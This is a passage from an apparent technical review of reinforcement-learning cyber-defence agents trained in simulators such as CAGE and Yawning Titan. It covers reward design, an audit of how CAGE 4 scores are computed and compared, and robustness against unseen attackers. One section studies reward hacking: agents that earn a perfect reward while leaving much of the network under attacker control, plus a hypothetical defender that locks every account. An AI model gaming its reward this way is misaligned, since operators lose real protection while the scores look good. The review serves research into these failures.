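In Yawning Titan, dispersion across time was more than 20 times as high for the dense rewards as for the two best sparse ones. Part of the gap may come from the scale of the returns, since a sparse positive return cannot exceed 100 while a dense one can be thousands below zero. In MiniCAGE, the sparse negative reward produced the steadiest training but the worst defenders.

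The evidence on differences between runs is mixed. In Yawning Titan, the variation between runs was 0.12 for both the sparse positive and plain dense rewards, and 0.19 for the sparse positive-negative reward. In MiniCAGE, it was 0.46 and 0.47 for the two best sparse rewards and 0.31 for the standard reward, so training with those sparse rewards was less repeatable by this measure.

### A smaller advantage in MiniCAGE

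MiniCAGE is a harder test of the claim because its hosts differ in value and the attacker must cross three subnets. The researchers again trained PPO 25 times with each reward, this time against the B-line attacker. Values in the table are averages per 100-step episode unless noted otherwise.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
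| Compromised nodes per step | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Same, in the worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker gained full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Same, for enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Same, for user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
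| Uses of Restore | 66.33 | 75.18 | 28.60 | 85.58 |

The difference between 1.29 and 1.41 is small, at about an eighth of a node per step. It is probably real, because it is about two standard errors, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51).

Defenders trained with the sparse positive reward mostly confined the attacker to user machines, where they also used most of their Restores. Against defenders trained with the standard reward, the attacker often gained full control of enterprise hosts and the operational server, but these defenders almost always stopped it before it could disrupt the factory. An organisation that cares most about keeping the factory running might prefer the standard-reward defenders, since the sparse positive ones allowed about nine times as many disruptions and did worse in the worst cases.

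The sparse positive reward probably explains those failures. Once the attacker has left the user subnet, the agent earns nothing whether it saves or loses the operational server. Bates and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have explored enough, or that sacrificing enterprise hosts may be the best way to protect the operational server.

The researchers also scored every defender on the standard CAGE 2 reward. Agents trained directly on that reward averaged −0.99 points per step, only slightly better than the −1.01 averaged by the sparse positive-negative agents.

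Both results are poor by the standards of CAGE 2. An average of −0.99 per step is about −99 per episode, whereas the organisers' PPO agent scored about −30 against the same attacker and CARDIFF about −14. CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE differ, but a gap this large suggests that the study compared sparse rewards with a weak version of standard training. The study doesn't show that a sparse reward would improve on the best CAGE 2 defenders.

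The findings also hold for DQN. In MiniCAGE, DQN agents trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 1.48 compromised nodes, compared with 1.57 for the standard reward. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive and sparse positive-negative rewards were again the two best.

### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Sparse rewards can be slow to learn from, so designers often add bonuses for useful intermediate steps. A badly chosen bonus creates a loophole. If a defender earned a point for every host it cleaned, it could earn more points by letting the intruder back in and cleaning the same host again.

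Potential-based shaping is designed to prevent this. The designer gives each situation a number, its potential, which is higher when the network is safer. The bonus for a step is

γ × (potential of the next situation) − (potential of this one)

If an infection lowers the potential by 5, the defender therefore loses about 5 bonus points. Cleaning the host returns about 5, so the defender gains nothing by repeating the cycle. In a fully observed task, this bonus does not change the best policy. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable potential exists when the defender sees only part of the network.

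A bonus that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy may not help much. Martinez and colleagues tested this kind of shaping in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, using a threat score calculated from the defender's observations. After 300,000 steps on CAGE 2, the best version scored −24.7 against B-line, compared with −21.5 for ordinary PPO and −17.9 for PPO with a bonus based on language-model advice, which has no such guarantee. Martinez and colleagues judged all the agents by the benchmark's own reward, so the scores don't measure whether the advice also improved protection in ways the reward misses.

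### Matching an organisation's priorities

An organisation's priorities may also change after training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tried to adjust a trained PPO defender without retraining it. They used the three standard goals of information security, which are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping services running).

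One study added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server to CAGE 2, for a total of 16 hosts, and excluded these three from the reward. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and front-end servers, and availability on all three.

Their method combines the PPO policy with a second policy that favours actions protecting the chosen goal. The probability of each action becomes

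(1 − α) × PPO probability + α × alignment probability

If PPO restores the database server with probability 0.02 and the alignment policy does so with probability 0.40, then α = 0.5 gives a combined probability of 0.21. The adaptive version sets α to 1 whenever the defender observes damage to a server that matters for the goal, and to 0 otherwise.

For comparison, the researchers also trained PPO with a bonus for protecting the chosen goal. They tested five training runs of each method on networks of up to 61 hosts. The table shows the results for confidentiality. "Aligned" is the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the goal. "Damage" is a weighted score for harm to all three goals, with confidentiality counting for 60%.

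| Defender | Aligned, 16 hosts | Return | Damage | Aligned, 61 hosts | Return | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 | 0.00 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| PPO with the largest training bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 0.35 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 | 0.50 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| Alignment policy alone | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 | 1.00 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
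| Adaptive | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 | 0.52 | −4,332 | 0.32 |

Ordinary PPO had by far the best return but protected the three servers no better than a defender that only monitored. This is an extreme case, because the researchers deliberately left those servers out of the reward. On 16 hosts, adding a training bonus for protecting the servers worked best, reducing the damage as much as the other methods did while losing fewer points.

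Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that the bonus stopped working on larger networks, perhaps because the agent encountered it too rarely or because the main reward outweighed it. For confidentiality, the failure looks less severe when measured by damage. The share of aligned actions fell to 0.06 on 61 hosts, but damage rose only to 0.35, close to the adaptive method's 0.32, so a defender can evidently protect a server without spending half its time on it. For availability, the bonus failed completely, with no aligned actions and as much damage as under ordinary PPO.

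The adaptive method reduced the damage in the availability test to 0.08 on 61 hosts, but its return fell to about −17,000, far below the return of a defender that only monitored. When the goal was integrity, overall damage at that size was almost the same as with ordinary PPO (0.62 compared with 0.61). The method also reacts only after the attacker has damaged a server, and its overall results differ little from those of a fixed equal mix. Its practical advantage is that an operator can change the goal without training a new defender.

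### Have trained defenders exploited their rewards?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. McFadden and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a defender that locks every account. Their survey found modelling errors in about 35% of papers, but most of the errors concerned states and transitions, so this figure doesn't measure how often reward hacking occurs.

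The agents trained on the sparse negative reward in Yawning Titan come closest to a documented case of high reward without good protection. They scored perfectly by keeping the attacker from taking every node, but left much of the network under its control. But the researchers included this reward for comparison, and no CAGE competition used it.

CARDIFF's constant use of Remove is a weaker case, because using it on healthy hosts did not earn any points.

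The defender loses points when it restores a host on which the attacker has only limited access. In the episodes that Claypoole and colleagues visualised, the attacker repeatedly exploited a host and the defender immediately restored it. They consider this an overreaction, but some of these Restores may have been sensible precautions, since Remove fails if the attacker takes full control in the same step.

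A narrower reward can also make a defender worse at the original task. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* replaced CAGE 4's shared reward with one based on intruder sessions and service health in each agent's own part of the network, and stopped sending observations to an agent while it was busy with a long action. PPO trained with both changes scored about −6,300, compared with −2,825 for ordinary PPO. The paper suggests that the new reward may not have adequately reflected users' access to services, but the change to observations may also have contributed.

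## What does a CAGE Challenge 4 score measure?

A CAGE 4 score is the average number of points a team of defenders loses per episode. It depends on how well the team keeps the attacker out, how often it orders a Restore, and luck. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit measuring how much each of these contributes.

The audit covers KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained policies are public. None of the four teams that placed above KEEP in the competition released its code or policy. The auditors reran both defenders and reproduced their published scores.

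The challenge's evaluation script saves the actions each agent carried out, but not the reward at each step or the hosts the attacker controlled. Rice and colleagues therefore built their own recorder. Depending on the experiment, it also saves the orders sent to the agents (the actions a policy or supervisor requests) and, for KEEP, the true state of the network. Comparing orders with actions showed that some orders were never carried out.

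### Orders that the simulator discards

Under TTCP's rules, an agent must finish its current action before starting another, so a Restore keeps it busy for five steps. The simulator still accepts an order for every agent at every step, including busy ones.

1. It checks that the order is valid.
2. If the agent is idle, the action starts. If the agent is busy, the simulator discards the order, without saving it for later or reporting an error.
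3. It records Sleep as the busy agent's action for that step.
4. It calculates the reward and deducts one point for every Restore order it received, including the discarded ones.

Suppose an agent starts a Restore in step 1 and receives another Restore order in each of steps 2 to 5. The first Restore finishes in step 5, and the other four never run. The extra orders have no effect on the network, but the team loses 5 points instead of 1. When Rice and colleagues sent four Restores to a busy agent, each lost the team a point and none changed what the agent did.

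An agent can avoid penalties for discarded orders if it knows when it is busy. The simulator's raw observation includes a marker for this, but the list of numbers that TTCP documents as the agent's observation omits it. An agent trained on that list would have to track how long its own actions take. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both read the marker. While an agent is busy, H-MARL Expert allows it only to sleep, and KEEP does not choose an action for it. Their published scores therefore include no penalties for discarded orders.

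To measure what these checks are worth, the auditors switched them off in the finished defenders and ran the same 100 episodes again.

| Measure, per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average return with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Average return without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost by switching it off | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restore orders sent to busy agents | 102.58 | 145.98 |

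In each of the 100 episodes, H-MARL Expert took the same actions with and without its check, so its entire loss comes from the penalty. Switching off KEEP's check also changed its later random choices, but the extra penalties still account for its whole loss, within the margin of error. Without the checks, the gap between the two defenders' scores would shrink from 50.89 points to 4.49, although the protection the defenders provide would hardly change.

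These figures come from removing a safeguard from two policies that had trained with it. Nobody has measured the loss for an agent trained on the documented observation. Such an agent might learn to send fewer useless orders.

One published defender appears to have sent orders while it was still busy, which the simulator discards. Castro and colleagues tested this defender, which is based on a language model, in 2025. It received the busy marker but had no Sleep action to choose. They grouped 499 of its decisions from one episode by the reason it gave. In one group of 101, the typical decision was to order an Analyse while a decoy was still in progress.

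The problem also misled the auditors, who had built their recorder to study how much a human supervisor adds to a trained defender. They replaced the human with a rule that is given the intruder's location and orders Restores there. In tests against an attacker focused on disruption, only 60.5% of the rule's orders to KEEP's agents ran, and only 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL Expert's agents did.

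H-MARL Expert appeared harder to direct than KEEP mostly because its agents were busy more often. The auditors first concluded that it was harder to direct because the supervisor closed only 17% of the gap between the unsupervised defender and a perfectly informed rule, compared with 54% for KEEP. When the supervisor waited for agents to be idle, about 99% of its orders ran, and it closed 73% of the gap for H-MARL Expert and 74% for KEEP.

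The challenge's maintainers regard discarding actions as intended behaviour. In April 2024, the challenge lead told a user who had asked that the simulator ignores additional actions while a defender is carrying one out. Rice and colleagues accept that design but object that the simulator gives no error, leaves the busy marker out of the documented observation and deducts points for Restores that never run. CAGE 2 cannot have this problem because its actions finish in one step. It is unknown whether CyberWheel has it.

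### How much of the score is the Restore charge?

A defender that never sends orders to busy agents still loses a point for every Restore it carries out. The next table shows this penalty separately from the others.

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore charge | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| All other penalties | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |
| Total | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |

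The charge makes up 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's loss and 41.4% of KEEP's, and it accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between their losses. The remaining 10.63 points are less than the 14.9-point difference between two evaluations of KEEP.

Both defenders trained with the Restore penalty and might have learned to restore more often without it, so their scores would not necessarily be nearly equal if the penalty did not exist. The score already penalises the work that users lose during a Restore, so the extra point deducted for each Restore is a separate judgement about how undesirable the action is.

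Singh and colleagues also mention this penalty in their paper on H-MARL Expert, and a user raised it with the maintainers in 2024. The maintainers replied that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code unchanged, because a change would prevent comparisons between agents after the challenge. The reward tables still omitted the penalty in the October 2025 version that Rice and colleagues audited.

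A team that does nothing loses about 6,593 points per episode. KEEP avoids about 97% of that loss and H-MARL Expert about 98%. The charge matters because researchers are comparing defenders that already score near the top of this scale.

### Why a published score is one draw

The evaluation script fixes the seed for the simulated network but not for the agent's random choice of actions, so the same command can return different scores. When the auditors ran a two-episode evaluation of KEEP twice with the same network seeds, KEEP scored −196.5 and then −181.

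To find out how much the picks matter, they ran KEEP on the same 100 simulated networks four times, each time with different random picks. For a given network, the return had a standard deviation of 59.39 points between runs. The difference in difficulty between networks had a standard deviation of only 21.03. Variances are the squares of these numbers, so the share due to the agent's own picks is

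59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

The 95% interval for this share is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few highly variable episodes have a large influence. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72.0%. The share includes everything that follows from a pick, such as the attacker moving to a different host because the defender restored one. A bad episode for KEEP therefore usually results from an unlucky sequence of events rather than an unusually difficult network.

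Averaging over 100 episodes reduces this noise, but a single evaluation's score still has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Even with four evaluations per defender, the 95% intervals were about 20 points wide.

| Defender | Average of four evaluations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

These two defenders' scores are far enough apart that their order is not in doubt. But the top two entries on the competition leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the standard error of that gap is about 9 points, and a second evaluation could easily reverse their order. The leaderboard gives only one average per entry, so readers can't check how much the scores vary. The CAGE 2 leaderboard also gave a 95% interval and the seed.

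Fixing the seed used to sample the agent's actions would make a score repeatable, but the score would still reflect only one set of sampled actions. Always choosing the most probable action removes the randomness but changes how the defender behaves. KEEP scored −552.22 this way, nearly three times its usual loss. Anyone publishing a score therefore needs to state which method they used. All of this variation comes from testing a single trained policy, and retraining KEEP produced a much wider spread.

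### When is a recovery correct?

Some papers report recovery precision alongside the score, which is the share of recovery actions (Restores and Removes) that the defender used on hosts that needed them. Recovery precision should show whether a defender disturbs healthy machines, but the result depends on how the researchers decide which hosts needed recovery.

Rice and colleagues compared two criteria for counting a recovery as correct. The first, which Singh and colleagues used, is that the intruder was on the host just before the action finished. The second is that the defender had received an alert about the host and had not yet dealt with it. The last row of the table combines Restores and Removes in proportion to how often KEEP used them (77.1 and 102.6 times per episode, respectively).

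| KEEP's actions | Intruder really on the host | Alert not yet dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 45.6% | 71.6% |
| Remove | 24.1% | 53.9% |
| Both | 33.3% | About 61% |

The second criterion is more lenient because alerts do not expire. If a user sets off a false alert at step 50 and the defender restores that healthy machine at step 200, the action still counts as correct. The auditors reconstructed the alerts from KEEP's observations, and warn that their method may inflate the percentages in the last column.

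The first criterion better shows how well KEEP finds the intruder. On average, the intruder was on 18.9% of the hosts that KEEP could restore. KEEP's Restores therefore hit compromised hosts more than twice as often as random choices would, while its Removes were only slightly better than chance.

Precision is also a poor guide to the score unless the number of orders is known. In another experiment, the auditors had their supervising rule order a Restore whenever a host was known to be compromised, and let KEEP act otherwise. The combined defender's Restores were correct 65.2% of the time, but it scored −520.29. The rule had sent about 402 Restore orders per episode, and the simulator discarded most of them. When the rule waited until agents were idle before sending orders, the defenders carried out exactly the same actions as before in every episode but scored −192.84. Precision was unchanged,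 and the 327-point difference came entirely from the discarded orders.

### Five tables of scores

To compare two scores, readers need to know four things about each: which trained policy and code produced it, how the researchers sampled the episodes and measured the spread, what they scored and in which scenario, and which attacker the defender faced. Rice and colleagues checked the competition leaderboard and the four 2026 papers that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or H-MARL, and found that none of the five gives all this information.

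Two of the papers introduce defenders. In *ACDZero* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues train a PPO policy to imitate a tree search, so the finished defender can act without searching. *HC-MARL* (2026), by Qu and colleagues, describes a hierarchical team. The other two, *Trident* and *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), test attackers.

| Comparison | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| Competition leaderboard | The seeds, the sampling method and the spread of each score |
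| Li and colleagues | What counts as a correct recovery, and why KEEP's spread is so small |
| *HC-MARL* | Whether the scores include the Restore charge |
| *Trident* | Which retrained version of KEEP produced its score |
| *No One Architecture Fits All* | Which H-MARL policy it tested, and how much the results vary |

Li and colleagues report scores of −150.03 for their defender and −193.68 for KEEP, which exactly matches KEEP's leaderboard score. They call the gap a 29.2% improvement, although it is 22.5% of KEEP's score. They did not compare their defender with H-MARL Expert, whose published score of −129.53 is better. They give KEEP's standard deviation as 21.07, whereas the audit measured 49 to 83 over the same number of episodes. They do not explain why their defender without tree search has exactly the same average and standard deviation as KEEP.

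They report precision of 61% for KEEP and 71% for their own defender but don't define a correct recovery. The KEEP figure matches the combined result under the lenient alert criterion, so they may have used a similar criterion, but one match could be a coincidence.

Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO baseline scored −597.28. Ordinary PPO teams in other papers scored from about −180 (with extended observations) to −2,825, so knowing that a team uses PPO does little to predict its score. Li and colleagues attribute their baseline's result to its fixed list of inputs, which cannot adapt to changing networks. According to the audit, that list also lacks the busy marker, so penalties for discarded Restores may explain part of the low score.

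*HC-MARL* reports scores of −131.6 and −146.2 for its two versions and compares them with −181.62 for H-MARL, but that is the score of H-MARL Meta, the weaker version, which uses a learned selector. *HC-MARL* also uses seven defending agents, whereas the benchmark has five. The most puzzling discrepancy is between its scores and its table of actions, which lists about 230 Restores per episode for the version that scored −146.2. At a penalty of one point each, those Restores alone would bring the score to about −230. Either the scores leave out this penalty, or the scored runs used far fewer Restores than the runs in the table.

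The settings stored with *Trident*'s copy of KEEP differ from those in the paper, which include a narrower clipping range and a smaller network. It is unclear whether that copy produced the published score. *No One Architecture Fits All* avoids some of these problems by reporting how often attacks succeed instead of the reward, and by recalculating its results from its own records.

The auditors had not asked the other researchers about these discrepancies when they published, and some may have simple explanations.

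### A checklist for future scores

To make scores comparable, Rice and colleagues ask researchers to report five things.

1. The exact policy file and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
2. How the agent picked its actions, the seeds for the network and the policy, the number of episodes, and what any ± figure measures.
3. What the score counts and in which scenario. For precision, this includes how the researchers decided that a host needed recovery.
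4. The attacker.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders or to completed actions, with the number of Restores of each kind.

The first four items adapt existing advice on reporting reinforcement learning results, while the last is specific to simulators in which actions take time. The audit also proposes that CAGE 4 report an error when an agent is busy, include the busy marker in the documented observation, and penalise only the Restores it accepts.

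These changes would help new agents but could make their scores harder to compare with old ones. The maintainers gave that reason for leaving the Restore penalty unchanged in 2024. The checklist avoids this problem because it doesn't change the simulator. If a paper reports how many Restores its defender ordered, readers can separate the penalty from the rest of the score.

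## Do trained defenders hold up against attackers they have not met?

Trained defenders often do much worse against attackers they have not met. In MiniCAGE, PPO defenders lost 19 points per episode against the attacker they trained against and 104 against the benchmark's other attacker. Training against a range of attackers reduces the worst losses, but the best evidence that this works on new attackers comes from tests in which the new attackers closely resembled those used in training.

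### Why a new attacker changes the task

PPO assumes a fixed transition function, which includes the attacker's behaviour. For a given state and a given action by the defender,

probability of a next state = sum, over the attacker's possible actions, of (probability that the attacker picks the action) × (probability of that next state, given both sides' actions)

The first factor depends on the attacker, while the simulator's rules fix the second. So if the attacker changes tactics, the defender faces a different transition function on the same network.

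For example, suppose an intruder in CAGE 2 has just gained limited access to an enterprise server. Restore loses the defender 1 point. Remove loses nothing unless the intruder takes full control in the same step, in which case the defender loses 2 points, one for that step and one for the Restore it needs next. If the intruder does this 90% of the time, Remove loses 1.8 points on average, so Restore is better. If the intruder does it 20% of the time, Remove loses 0.4 points on average and is the better choice, even though the alerts are identical.

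A defender that trains against the fast intruder therefore learns to restore. Restoring is its best response, the strategy with the highest payoff against a fixed opponent. PPO only approximates the best response, and training doesn't reward the defender for doing well against any other attacker. The defender also gets little practice in situations that its training attacker never creates. For instance, a defender trained against B-line rarely has to protect hosts off that attacker's direct route.

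Security papers often ignore this problem. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not deal with changing conditions in their task and another 13 did so only partly. The most common shortcoming was assuming that other actors, such as the attacker, would always behave the same way.

### Swapping the attackers in MiniCAGE

McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders against B-line, Meander, or both, then tested each kind of defender in all three conditions. The table gives average returns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

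| Trained against | Tested on B-line | Tested on Meander | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Both | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

McFadden and colleagues conclude that mixed training beats training on one script, both when the attacker is unfamiliar to the single-script defender and when the test includes both attackers. The results support the first claim: the mixed defenders lost 25 fewer points than the B-line specialists against Meander, and 39 fewer than the Meander specialists against B-line. Support for the second claim is weaker, because the mixed defenders' score of −60.2 in the test with both attackers is not clearly better than the B-line specialists' −61.4.

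Mixed training did narrow the range of results. Depending on the attacker, the B-line specialists lost 19 or 104 points, while the mixed defenders lost 40 or 79. An organisation that doesn't know who will attack might prefer the narrower range even though the average is about the same. But the mixed defenders had trained against both scripts, so their scores don't show how they would do against a third.

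Defenders with mixed training lost about twice as much to B-line as the B-line specialists did. CARDIFF avoided this in CAGE 2 by keeping its two specialists separate. According to *Beyond CAGE*, the winner of the first CAGE challenge also trained one PPO policy against each script, then trained a third policy to choose between them. Both designs work well when the attacker behaves like one of the two scripts, but neither has a specialist for any other attacker.

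### Who moves first

The attacker's timing can matter as much as its strategy. McFadden and colleagues also varied which side acts first within each step. They tested each defender with the order it had trained on, the reverse order and a random order.

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
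| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

Defenders trained to move first lost 17.2 points when they did so and 72.7 when the attacker moved first. For defenders trained to move second, the loss rose only from 15.8 to 21.0 when the order was reversed. This may be because a defender that moves first learns to block attacks in advance, for instance with a decoy, and those actions come too late when the attacker moves first. A defender that moves second has to learn to clean up after an attack, which is useful in either order.

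Defenders that always trained with the attacker going first, which is the harder condition, did better in random-order tests than defenders that trained with random order. The attacker-first group scored −18.3, compared with −24.6 for the random-order group, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

It is unclear whether the defender or the attacker usually moves first. McFadden and colleagues describe defender-first as MiniCAGE's original order, while Bates and colleagues call attacker-first the standard in CAGE 2. If a paper doesn't state the order, anyone who reuses its defender could therefore assume the wrong one.

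Bates and colleagues studied turn order in Yawning Titan. They trained and tested each defender with the same turn order, so their results measure how hard each order is to learn and don't test whether a policy transfers to another. In their random version, chance decides who acts first in the opening step, and the order then switches every step, so the attacker sometimes acts twice in a row. The next table gives the average number of compromised nodes per step on the 50-node network for three of their reward functions.

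| Reward in training | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order | Best run with random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 | 0.94 |
| Plain dense | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 | 27.67 |

Defenders trained with the two sparse rewards kept the network almost clean when the order was fixed. When the order was random, the attacker held an average of 18 to 27 nodes, though the best of the 25 runs with each reward kept the average below one. So a good defence was possible, but PPO usually failed to find it. Bates and colleagues recommend random order as the default for evaluation.

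### A more damaging attacker in CAGE 4

Rice and colleagues wrote a variant of CAGE 4's standard attacker that focuses on disruption, and tested the released KEEP and H-MARL Expert policies against it.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Impact-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points against the new attacker. A single evaluation of KEEP against this attacker has a standard error of about 32 points, which is too small for random variation to explain the increase. The auditors wrote the attacker by hand and did not search for weaknesses in either defender, so a deliberate search might find an attack that causes larger losses.

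The decline was gradual, with KEEP losing about 317, 325, 539, 773 and 928 points against five attackers between the standard one and the impact-focused one. H-MARL Expert also kept its lead over KEEP, so the ranking of these two defenders on the standard benchmark held for an attacker the benchmark does not include.

The impact-focused attacker would do more harm to any team, so the larger losses do not measure brittleness alone. The audit's hand-written rule, which knows exactly where the intruder is, gives a rough estimate of the unavoidable harm. The audit's figures imply that this rule loses about 270 points against the same attacker, so perfect information would prevent most of KEEP's loss. A real defender sees only alerts, and how much loss it could prevent with them is unknown.

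*Trident* and *No One Architecture Fits All* also test learned CAGE 4 defenders against new attackers, including some that use language models.

### Training against a population

Retraining the defender whenever a new attacker beats it can lead back to an earlier defender. In the MiniCAGE results, an attacker facing the B-line specialists does best by switching to Meander. The defender's best reply is the Meander specialist, but it loses more to B-line than to Meander, so the attacker switches back. The B-line specialist is then the best defender again.

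Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) avoid this by keeping both sides' old policies. An "oracle" here is any method that produces a best response, and PPO can serve as one. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* describes the following procedure.

1. Start with a few attackers and defenders. Run every pairing in the simulator many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
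2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the table. This consists of one mixture of defenders and one of attackers, chosen so that neither side can gain by changing its own mixture. A mixture gives the probability of using each policy in an episode.
3. Train a new defender against attackers drawn from the attacker mixture, and a new attacker against defenders drawn from the defender mixture.
4. Add both to the population, measure their payoffs against the existing policies, and return to step 2. Stop when neither new policy improves on its side's current mixture.

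The MiniCAGE scores can serve as a small payoff table if every point the defender loses counts as a gain for the attacker. At equilibrium, the defender uses the policy trained on both scripts in about 32% of episodes and the Meander specialist in the other 68%. It never uses the B-line specialist, which loses too much to Meander. This mixture loses about 67 points on average, whichever script the attacker uses, while any of the three policies used alone could lose 79 or more. In the next round, PSRO would train a new attacker against the mixture, which might expose a weakness that neither script can exploit.

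This protection depends on accurate payoffs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* cites a proof that if no payoff is off by more than τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by leaving the estimated equilibrium. The widest interval in the MiniCAGE table is about ±18 points, which gives a limit of 36 points. Mixing improved the worst case by 12 points, so the MiniCAGE scores are too imprecise to guarantee any benefit.

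More simulation would narrow the intervals, but ten attackers and ten defenders already make 100 pairings, and each needs many episodes. The paper's method simulates the pairings that matter most to the equilibrium and predicts the rest. The paper also proves a tighter limit, which gives less weight to payoffs against policies the opponent rarely uses. On its test games, the new limits were four to six times tighter than 2τ.

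### What PoolFlip tested

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of PSRO to a much simpler security game. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Each can "flip" the resource to take control of it, check who owns it, or do nothing. Neither side sees the other's moves, so a defender may not detect that it has lost control until it flips or checks. Over a game of 100 steps, a player earns 1 point for each step it owns the resource, and loses 2 points for each flip and 1 for each check.

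The researchers trained PPO defenders against five scripted attackers. One flips at regular intervals, one flips in bursts, and one becomes more likely to flip the longer it has waited. The other two check at intervals and flip if they have lost the resource. After each round of training, the program tested the defender against all five. In the most successful version, a defender won a game if it owned the resource more than half the time, and the next round included more games against the attackers that were hardest to beat.

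For comparison, the researchers also used iterated best response, which trains the defender against one attacker after another. They then tested the defenders against seven attackers that had not appeared in training.

| Training method | Average reward, five training attackers | Average reward, seven unseen attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| PSRO, all attackers equally likely | 25.8 | 27.2 |
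| PSRO, 50% ownership target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| PSRO, 70% ownership target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The version with the 50% target scored more than twice as high as iterated best response against the unseen attackers. It also had the best average in training, so a developer could have chosen it without looking at the unseen results. Separate specialists for the five training attackers averaged 40.0, so using a single defender for all five lowered the average by about 9 points.

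Iterated best response shows the danger of training against attackers in sequence. Its defender almost matched the specialist against the last attacker (23.5 compared with 23.7). Against the attacker that flips in bursts, the second in the sequence, it scored 9.2 while the specialist scored 42.0.

However, the seven unseen attackers were not very new, since they use the same rules as the training attackers with different timing. Most also act less often, which may be why two of the PSRO versions scored slightly higher on unseen attackers than on familiar ones. About four-fifths of the best version's advantage over iterated best response came from three of the seven. One of these three flips in longer bursts than any training attacker, and even the best version averaged only 4.2 points against it.

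Cadet and colleagues report that their defenders did best against new attackers whose interval was a multiple of the four steps used in training. The pattern is strong in two of the PSRO versions. One, trained with all attackers equally likely, scored 55.1 against an attacker that flips every eight steps and 14.8 against one that flips every six. The 50% version scored 45.9 and 29.6, so it depended less on familiar timing.

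The main experiments also left out half of PSRO, because the population of attackers stayed fixed and no new attacker learned to beat the defender. In a separate test with a smaller penalty for checking, Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the learning agent to the population. The agent then performed worse against the scripts, and when trained agents played each other, they reached a stalemate in which both kept checking and retaking the resource. Cadet and colleagues expect this kind of training to be more useful in games with more actions.

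Researchers have also used related methods to prioritise security alerts and, in a system called MACTA, to detect attacks that exploit the timing of a processor's cache.

### Exploitability on CAGE 2

Testing a defender against a list of new attackers cannot rule out a worse one. Exploitability addresses this by measuring how much an opponent gains by switching to its best response against a given policy. In MiniCAGE, an attacker facing the B-line specialist gains 85 points by switching from B-line to Meander, while one facing the Meander specialist gains only 18 by switching from Meander to B-line. These figures cover only two attack scripts, whereas a full measurement would consider every strategy the simulator permits.

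In *AI vs. AI*, a poster from the British engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, Miles reports such measurements for military cyber defence. Miles argues that a defender on a military network needs to be robust before deployment, because poor connections and security rules may prevent anyone from retraining it there. The method, which Miles credits to BAE Systems, resembles PSRO. It builds generations of attackers and defenders, then combines the defenders in proportions given by a Nash equilibrium.

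| Environment | Attacker's learning method | Exploitability before | Exploitability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE (another network simulator) | Genetic algorithm | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

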